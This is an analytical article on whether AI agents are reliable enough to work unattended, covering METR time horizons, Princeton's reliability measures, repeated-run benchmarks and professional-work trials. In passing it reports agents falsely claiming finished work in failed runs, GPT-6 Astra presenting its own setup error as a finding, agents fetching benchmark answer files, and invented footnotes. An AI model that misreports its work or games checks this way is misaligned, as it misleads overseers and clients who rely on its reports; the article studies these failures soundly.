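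In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. Still, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can narrowly meet the minimum standard and still not be worth running. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

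These results are limited evidence because METR has only a few such tasks and its own researchers did much of the scoring. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the reliability framework described in the first section, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

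Even so, they bear directly on the third threshold, an agent that can replace an employee. An employee constantly has to decide what is worth doing, and has no program to score the work. Supervision also helps less here. A programmer can run a test suite in minutes, but a researcher has to think through an evaluation design to judge whether it is any good, which may take a large part of the time needed to write one.

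### What the curve shows about reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has objected that succeeding half the time is not reliability. His objection holds for most unattended work. By the break-even formula given earlier, an agent with a 50% success rate is worth leaving unattended only if a failure costs less than twice the labour it saves. At 80% the limit is five times, and at 99% it is a hundred times. A wrong payment or a deleted database can easily cost more than that.

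The tests are most informative near the middle of the curve, at the 50% horizon, because agents both pass and fail many tasks there. METR does not present this horizon as a measure of reliability. It also publishes the 80% horizon and reports that the two have followed very similar trends. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow similar trends too.

The data do support a real gain in reliability. METR's first curve for GPT-5, released in August 2025, implies that the model failed about a third of one-hour tasks. The curve for the early Mythos Preview, eight months later, implies a failure rate of 9%, which is roughly the first nine of reliability (90% success) on tasks of that length. The best 80% horizon grew from about 15 minutes in early 2025 to about three hours in spring 2026, so anyone who could tolerate one failure in five could hand over much longer tasks.

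However, the gap between the two horizons has not closed. In the table above, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with four to six times in the original paper. Agents have become more dependable on tasks of a fixed length because the whole curve of success rate against task length has shifted towards longer tasks. They have not become noticeably more dependable on tasks near the limit of their ability, and people tend to give them longer tasks as they improve.

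A model's rank can also depend on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so Gemini looks like the better choice for someone who needs one-hour tasks done dependably. This reversal may be noise. METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each model, but Fithian found that a version with one shared slope predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. If all models do have the same slope, each one's 80% horizon is its 50% horizon divided by the same constant. The 80% figure would then add no information about reliability, and the formula alone would produce similar trends at the two levels.

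An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent performs. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, where the curve puts its success rate at 50%, it always passed about a third of the tasks and always failed another third. Taken at face value, those results give it a consistency score of at least 0.67 on Rabanser and colleagues' scale.

"Always" here means six times out of six, which is weak evidence of dependability. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all six runs 53% of the time. Six passes rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 39%. GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it "always" completed, and METR's tests cannot identify which.

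### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

The simplest obstacle to measuring horizons at a 99% success rate is that the tasks would have to be very short. Extending the curve for the early Mythos Preview to that rate cuts its horizon from 17 hours to about three and a half minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon would be 19 seconds. METR would need many tasks this short, which are harder to design and to time people on. METR also warns that results at that level would depend much more on its choices of method.

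The number of tasks is a second difficulty. With METR's estimate of about 300 diverse tasks in each band of length, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three. By chance it could easily fail one or six, which would suggest a success rate of 99.7% or 98%. Repeating the same 300 tasks would not help much, because the test is meant to measure how the agent does across different tasks.

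Faulty tasks would do even more damage. If 1% of tasks have a bug that makes success impossible, an agent that would otherwise succeed 99% of the time scores about 98%, which doubles its apparent failure rate. METR is still some way from a fault rate that low. When it built Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, together almost a third of the suite. It generally did so because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to cheat on. Faults on that scale make a 50% horizon slightly less precise, since agents fail half the tasks near it anyway, but their effect would be much larger than the 1% failure rate that defines a 99% horizon.

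METR expects the 99% horizon to follow the same trend as the others. This is reasonable but untested, and it would be wrong if models have the minimum failure rate discussed earlier.

### Wide intervals and a handful of long tasks

Another complaint is that METR's estimates are too uncertain to rank models. The table supports this. All six intervals for the 50% horizon include nine hours, and all six for the 80% horizon include 100 minutes. Based on those figures alone, all six models could be equally good.

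Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest. The intervals show how much an estimate might change if METR used an entirely new set of tasks, but it ran these models on the same suite, so an unlucky selection of tasks would tend to lower all their horizons together. METR nevertheless agrees that its intervals are "still very wide", and its researchers see little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last one. METR added long tasks partly to narrow the intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the first suite to 2.3 times on the second.

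*How to game the METR plot* argues that because so few tasks take more than eight hours, getting a few of them right can greatly lengthen the horizon estimated by the logistic curve. A model might do so through luck or because its developer trained it on similar problems. Small changes to the analysis can also affect the estimates. METR first reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then reduced it to 12.0 in March 2026 after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curve. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

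The overall trend still holds, because even a 47% increase is little more than half a doubling, and horizons have doubled about four times since early 2025. But a forecast that starts from the latest model's exact horizon relies too heavily on that number.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. The instructions are complete, the agent needs nobody else's cooperation, and a program can check whether it succeeded. METR accepts this criticism and has produced some of the best evidence for it. In its original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

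In one of those later studies, software maintainers reviewed code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. All the code had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, according to METR's *Notes*. The study shows that a test suite, the easy check that makes supervised coding so attractive, misses many of the faults a maintainer would object to. It does not show that agents cannot write acceptable code, since METR adds that they might do better with more careful prompting or human feedback.

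The size of the gap in ordinary work is disputed. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about why. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to compare 80% horizons on real tasks with estimates based on METR's chart. According to Faisal, the real-task horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The chart-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

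For those multiples, Naam, an author and investor, compares real work with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rather than with METR's own measurements. The extrapolated 80% horizon for the best models in September is 26.7 hours, about what METR measured in November at the much easier level of 50%. With the 3.1 hours that METR measured for the early Mythos Preview, the gap falls to about 12 times OpenAI's figure and 21 times Google's. The comparison is rough because it involves different models, but the gap is still large, at three and a half to four and a half doublings, or 13 to 16 months at the current pace.

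### Beyond software

In response to criticism that it mostly tests software, METR says that horizons in other fields are growing at a similar rate, though from very different starting points. It found that horizons in maths were fairly close to those in software, but those in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. An agent with a one-hour horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of only about a minute in visual computer use. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

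Task length may not be the right measure of difficulty for every set of tasks. Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI quite well across METR's suite as a whole. But on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price, which should reflect the hours involved, and a model's chance of completing it. If long and short jobs are equally hard for an agent, its time horizon has no clear meaning.

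Karpathy's complaint in 2025 that agents could not do computer use therefore fits METR's findings, even though horizons in software were already growing quickly. The same weakness affects the form-filling and restaurant bookings that Weil promised. If horizons for such chores double as fast as those for software, they would make up a hundredfold deficit in about two years at the 3.6-month pace, or almost four at the older seven-month pace. Agents would then be as reliable at these chores as they are at software today, which on METR's evidence is roughly one nine (90%) on hour-long tasks.

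## Experiments that run the same task again and again

An airline that uses an agent to process refund requests needs to know whether the agent will handle the same request correctly every time. A success rate averaged over many different tasks does not show this, so some researchers give an agent each task several times. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

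An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts (pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸), but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8 is 0.9⁸). Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works, so it suits supervised use. Pass^k is a better guide to unattended use, where every attempt counts. It came into use with τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and later benchmarks such as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) have adopted it.

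The 43% figure assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance on every task. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average, but its pass^8 is also 90%. If the average success rate is a, pass^k lies between a^k and a. The further pass^k falls below a, the more erratic the agent is.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The most detailed study of this kind is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. The final version, published at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, covers 15 models released over about two years. It uses twelve measures of reliability, grouped into four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety).

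Four of the measures concern consistency. The first, outcome consistency, is the (2p − 1)² score described earlier. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three, so a single failure in five lowers the score by almost two-thirds. Two more measures compare the agent's actions across runs, one by the mix of actions and the other by their order. These matter to a company that has to audit its agents. The fourth, resource consistency, measures how much the cost and time vary from run to run.

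The three robustness measures cover tool faults, changes in data formats and reworded instructions. Each is the agent's success rate under the changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 60% to 45% when users reword their instructions scores 0.75 for prompt robustness.

For predictability, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is. To measure calibration, they sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compute

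1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An agent that states 90% confidence on 100 tasks and gets 60 right scores 0.7. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen success more confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. An agent that states 70% confidence on everything and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration, but its discrimination is no better than guessing, and its owner learns nothing about which results to check. The Brier score combines both qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

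The two safety measures are how often the agent breaks a rule and how severe the breaches are. The overall score is the unweighted average of the other three dimensions, using only the Brier score for predictability.

### How the researchers ran the tests

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps, and people answer more than 90% of them correctly. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on τ-bench, some of the faulty answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling.

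The researchers planned five runs of each task under identical conditions. They also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. To test sensitivity to formats, they renamed data fields and changed how dates and times appeared. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules.

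They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls, but few of these would have reached the agent. In their published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of clearing the fault. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) remain after all three retries, so the agent would have met one on about 2% of its calls. Most models scored close to 1 for fault robustness, but with so few faults, this is weak evidence that they cope with unreliable tools.

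### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Their dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists 15 models, whose average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 17% to 80% and whose overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

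The table compares Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The GAIA scores come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on GAIA. The τ-bench scores come from the university's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its companion pages for the other two models.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination | Runs with no broken rule |
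|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 12.9% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 99% |
| GAIA: GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33.2% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 100% |
| GAIA: GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 99% |
| τ-bench: Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 36% |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 95% |
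| τ-bench: GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 94% |

The researchers say that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. The plain GPT-5.2 in the table scored lower than GPT-5.5, so they are presumably comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode, which they tested separately.

Calibration and rule-following improved most. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in almost two-thirds of its τ-bench runs, whereas GPT-5.5 did so in about one run in 16. GPT-5.5's rate is no better than GPT-5.2's and is still high for an agent that issues refunds without review. Its breaches were also fairly serious, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Across all the models, the most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

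Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but have improved much less at telling which of their answers are wrong. The most accurate model on GAIA, at 79%, had a discrimination score of only 0.57. The table shows a clear gain on τ-bench, but when Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents could raise their accuracy there by skipping the tasks they were least confident about, most did no better than by skipping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An owner who reviews only the cases an agent is unsure of would therefore miss many of its failures.

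Prompt robustness varied widely on GAIA. GPT-5.2 lost about a quarter of its successes when the wording changed, and GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth. Rewording lowered success less on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, while an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question can start a different web search.

The consistency results are the most confusing. Claude 3 Haiku ties for the highest outcome consistency on GAIA because it fails almost every task on every run. GPT-5.5 scores far lower, but it is not typical. The four most accurate models on GAIA all scored 0.83 or 0.84 for consistency, with accuracies of 69% to 79%, so an agent can be both capable and fairly consistent. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model varies more from run to run because it has more ways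 to solve a problem. Most models took similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

### What a flat consistency score leaves out

The paper describes five runs per task on τ-bench, but the dashboard's figures for these three models fit three runs of 26 tasks, or 78 runs in all. The accuracies of 20.5%, 60.3% and 79.5% correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78, and none of them matches a whole number of successes out of 130, the total for five runs per task. With three runs per task, the outcome consistency scores imply that Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-5.2 in consistency is therefore a difference of one task, which is too small to show that consistency improved or that it stalled.

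In the same tests, the number of tasks the agent completed on every run rose sharply. Claude 3 Haiku completed at most three, GPT-5.2 completed 12 or 13, and GPT-5.5, released four months later, completed 18 or 19. An airline would care about this number more than any other, but outcome consistency barely reflects it, because a task the agent always fails counts as much as one it always completes.

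The pattern is the same on GAIA. For both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, two runs of the same task ended differently between a quarter and a third of the time. But the chance of succeeding on both runs rose from about a fifth with GPT-5.2 to about half with GPT-5.5.

The finding that reliability has improved little is right about how consistently agents do the tasks they are capable of. But the amount of work they can do dependably has grown a lot, mainly because they have become more accurate.

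The overall score does not cleanly separate reliability from accuracy either. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score, which they use to measure predictability, tends to rise with accuracy once an agent succeeds more than half the time. An agent that always states its average success rate, a, as its confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a). At GPT-5.5's 79.5% success rate on τ-bench, that is 0.837. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, so by this measure its confidence was hardly more useful than a fixed number. Yet predictability accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise in overall reliability on τ-bench between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5.

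Different weights would therefore produce a different trend. On GAIA, a score based on consistency alone would show GPT-5.5 as less reliable than Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers call the equal weights a default and advise users to look at the measures that matter for their application. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends much the same measures for testing agents in finance, but it rejects combining them into one score and calls for firms to set minimum results before the runs begin.

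### Corrections and remaining limits

The published scores have already changed once. Princeton University's *Methodology* page from March 2026 gives an earlier formula for outcome consistency, which divided the variance between runs by p(1 − p), where p is the task's success rate. It used the sample variance, which is 25% larger than the population variance when there are five runs. For a task with four successes in five, the ratio was 1.25 and the score was −0.25, which the software rounded up to zero. Every task with mixed results scored zero, so a task with four successes in five scored the same as one with three.

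The researchers replaced the formula after four readers pointed out the error. They also found that agents working on GAIA questions could open the directory that held the file with the correct answer, and that some agents went straight to websites that host the benchmark's answers. Another bug had made every task with an Excel file fail. They fixed these problems, added newer models, and report that the general trend still holds.

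Errors in a benchmark can harm reliability scores more than accuracy. As Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains, an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident in its answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers dropped the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, but consistency did not reliably improve.

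Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program that runs the model and gives it tools, and have not yet tested Claude Code or Codex, which many programmers use. They also turned off random sampling for the models that allow it, but left reasoning models at their default settings. Most of the newer models are reasoning models, so the comparison may understate how much steadier the newer models have become.

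Five runs, like METR's six, are also too few to show that an agent has reached even 90% reliability (one nine) on a particular task, though they can show that it is erratic. The τ-bench scores seem to be based on three runs, which show even less.

The models on the dashboard are also no longer current. In late November the newest was still Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 date from April.

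### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They accept that this may be unnecessary for a perfectly accurate agent, which would also be perfectly consistent and could achieve perfect calibration by claiming to be certain every time, but they call this objection "practically vacuous" today. Agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Consistency still matters when two agents have the same accuracy, because engineers can find and fix failures that recur on the same tasks.

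At current levels of accuracy, the arithmetic supports measuring consistency separately. An agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy that minimum is only 0.36, so accuracy is a poor guide to how consistent the agent is. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, where a separate measure of consistency adds little.

Their point about harder benchmarks is less convincing. A new benchmark does not make a company's invoices harder to process. Agents could approach perfect accuracy, and therefore consistency, on a fixed job while remaining erratic on the field's hardest tasks. This is the most likely route to agents doing bounded tasks unattended, and it could happen even if Princeton's scores stayed low on each new benchmark.

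How reliable an agent must be depends on the stakes. In *New Paper*, an essay about the earlier preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the requirement at three to five nines for autonomous work where failure is serious, and doubted that agents based on language models were on course to reach it. They acknowledged that they could be wrong, since reliability might be improving fast even if it lags behind accuracy's rate of improvement, and a straight line through their results would reach 100% in three years. They rejected that extrapolation because, like Karpathy, they expect each nine to be about as hard as the last.

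On that premise, progress should be measured by how much the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks. Averaged over both benchmarks, the shortfall in overall reliability fell by a factor of 2.4 in roughly two years, from 0.31 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.13 for the best model, which is about 0.4 of a nine. The failure rate fell by a factor of 4.2 across the same models, or 0.6 of a nine. Reliability does lag accuracy by this measure, but by less than the researchers' description suggests, and at either pace gaining a single nine takes more than three years. The comparison is loose because the overall score averages very different quantities and is not a probability of success.

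### Tests of newer models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* provides the strongest evidence that consistency has since improved. It introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks in which the agent's actions change the records it works with. The researchers ran every task 20 times. GPT-5.2 had an average success rate of 46% and a pass^20 (the chance of succeeding 20 times in a row) of 12%. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58%, with a pass^20 of 47%. The average rose by about a quarter, while pass^20 roughly quadrupled. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Astra, with a pass^20 of 48%.

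These results go against the idea that consistency has stalled, at least for the best recent models. Most of OpenAI's gain also seems to be recent, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 22%. But more capable models were not always more consistent. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, more than any other model tested, but its pass^20 was just 18%. A company that saw only each model's best attempt would probably choose Kimi-K3, and would then run into problems if nobody checked its work.

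The pass^20 figures are slightly too high. The researchers estimate them by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 still contributes 36%. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 runs for 44 tasks, or 9% of the total, compared with its pass^20 figure of 12%. Even 20 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 14%, at 95% confidence. Astra may succeed 99% or 99.9% of the time on some of these tasks, but 20 runs are too few to tell.

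On harder work, even the best models are much less consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 27% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23%. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only nine of them. For Astra, the figures were 36 and 15 tasks. A programmer who can test several attempts would do better with Opus 5.5, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right would do better with Astra.

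In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1's total score was the most stable of any model, changing by only about 0.4 points between complete runs of the benchmark, yet its results on individual tasks varied the most. These variations cancelled out across the tasks, so anyone who compared only the totals would have concluded that it was the most consistent model.

Some failures also persist however often an agent tries. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents make the right decisions in analytical tasks with several stages, including whether to go ahead, take a different route or stop. When the right decision was to take a different route, 11 of the 13 agents tested had a pass^3 of zero, and the best reached 11%. One of the 11, GLM-5.3-Flash, failed all of these tasks on all three attempts, so it was perfectly consistent but of no use on them. Knowing when to depart from the plan is much of what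 Karpathy wanted from an intern.

An owner could tolerate persistent failures if the agent reported them, but agents often report success instead. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 survey, describes a study that ran ten models from different developers in Claude Code. In three-quarters of the failed runs, the agent reported in its final message that the work was complete.

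## Trials on real professional work

Several groups have tested AI by giving it the kind of work people are paid to do and asking people to judge the results. In the most recent trial, from November, Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

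### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

In Epoch AI's October round, six slightly older models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

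In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that Epoch AI scored AI models' work against the same checklist it would use for a member of staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI was happy to automate the task. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye wrote that if a person had submitted this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision every time.

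Models that score 65% are less than two-thirds of the way to automation, partly because they may be meeting the easier items on the checklist. Errors also compound across a checklist, as they do across the steps of a long task. A model that met each of ten independent items 65% of the time would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it would need to meet each one 93% of the time.

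The worst failure that Hong and colleagues describe came from GPT-6 Astra, which had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and only a reader who checked the set-up would have noticed the error. Fable 5.1 made a more visible mistake when it was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style. It had many examples to follow, but it produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

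Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgment. Models with freely downloadable weights struggled even with the clearly defined work. A person had to find and fix the mistakes in all of the output, and checking and correcting a chart is much quicker than doing the same for an experiment.

Fable 5.1 could, however, usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the trial and now partly automates it. Dropping the task makes sense in a test of what agents still can't do, but it also means the scores understate progress. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready.

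The trial also had only 11 tasks, so a model that failed all of them could still have a true success rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence. It allowed one attempt per task, so it cannot measure consistency. A single attempt without feedback is also a stricter test than most employees face, since colleagues normally comment on a draft before it goes out.

In February, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get an agent to do three of the organisation's tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each and giving the agent feedback. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he estimated when an agent would produce work he would use.

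| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's odds of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
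| Copy a finished article to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch AI's website | The main text reached Substack, but the agent made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho gave about 40 comments on the article, which fixed some problems, such as missing graphs, but new ones appeared. The copying task, which takes him about two hours, came closest to doing real damage when the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than 10,000 subscribers. The post was not sent, and Ho was watching and could step in.

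Epoch AI's trials bear mainly on threshold (c), an agent that can replace an employee, because the models received the information a new employee would get and a mixture of tasks. The models do not come close to that threshold. Ho also warns against assuming that a job will disappear once agents can do a set of tasks like this one. If an agent could prepare the questions for a podcast, for example, the interviewer would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

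### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance projects are a fairer test of threshold (b), unattended work on bounded tasks, because a freelancer gets a brief and some files, works alone, and hands over a result that the client accepts or refuses. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected such projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index has 240 projects from 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*.

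The projects all come from the freelance platform Upwork, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, put the average at 29 hours and $600. One project, which took 60 hours, was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of the earbuds' features. Another was an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments. The judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

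When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The Daily Beast reported that about half of the projects failed because the work was poor, and another third because the agents could not finish them. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

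A rise from six projects to 38 is too large to be luck, but better models were not the only cause. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress, because both ran in the same program. Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because it costs more to run.

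An agent that succeeds 16% of the time may not be worth trying even under supervision. If a freelancer has to redo every failure from scratch, the agent would save about $95 on an average project (15.8% of $600). An agent that cost more than that to run would lose money even before the cost of reviewing its work, and Fable 5 was allowed to spend up to $150. An agent with this success rate can't be used unsupervised, because about five in six projects would reach the client in a worse state than a professional's work.

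Some failures are hard to see. One client wanted a bathroom redesigned, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of the result. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, malformed model and an attractive picture made with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work.

These results also limit how far METR's time horizons apply outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate does not fall as projects get longer, and if anything rises slightly. Agents cannot do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, yet they finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. A forecast based on the doubling of task length is therefore little help in predicting when agents will be able to do this kind of work.

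The index is weighted heavily towards pictures, video and 3D models because judges must be able to assess the results by looking or listening. Agents are weaker at these than at text, so the automation rate probably understates how well they would do across all remote work.

### Why people reject work that passes the tests

Even in coding, where automatic tests work best, the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. If that rate held generally, and maintainers also rejected everything that failed the tests, an agent that scored 80% would produce usable code about 40% of the time.

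A test covers only what its author thought to check. It can confirm that a function returns the right number, but a maintainer also cares whether other people can read the code and whether it fits the rest of the project. Similarly, Fable 5.1's cluttered chart could have plotted every data point correctly and still have been useless to a reader. Training can widen the gap between passing tests and producing useful work, because models learn to pass the checks that developers reward. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a student for one particular exam.

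An AI judge could in principle look at the whole result as a person does. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The center adjusted the judge so that its acceptance rate on four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people 8.3%.

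The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them. But it made progress look much faster than it was. By the judge's count, Opus 4.8 was about six times as good as the older models, compared with two and a half times by the human count.

Companies that use one agent to check another may accept poor work. The AI judge accepted 45 of Opus 4.8's projects and people accepted 20, so at least 25 of the 45 were not good enough. The Center for AI Safety explains that inspecting a 3D model properly takes the same skill with professional software that agents lack when they build one. An AI checker may therefore miss the mistakes that an AI worker is most likely to make. AI checkers do better on text, though still not as well as people. OpenAI found that the automatic grader for its test of professional work agreed with experts about five percentage points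 less often than the experts agreed with each other.

### GDPval, and how an agent can win and still be unreliable

AI systems score far higher on GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, than on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, in nine of the largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals wrote the tasks, which take about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a customer. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

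According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional. In the first results, reported by CoinGeek, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on 47% of tasks and GPT-5 on 38.8%. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

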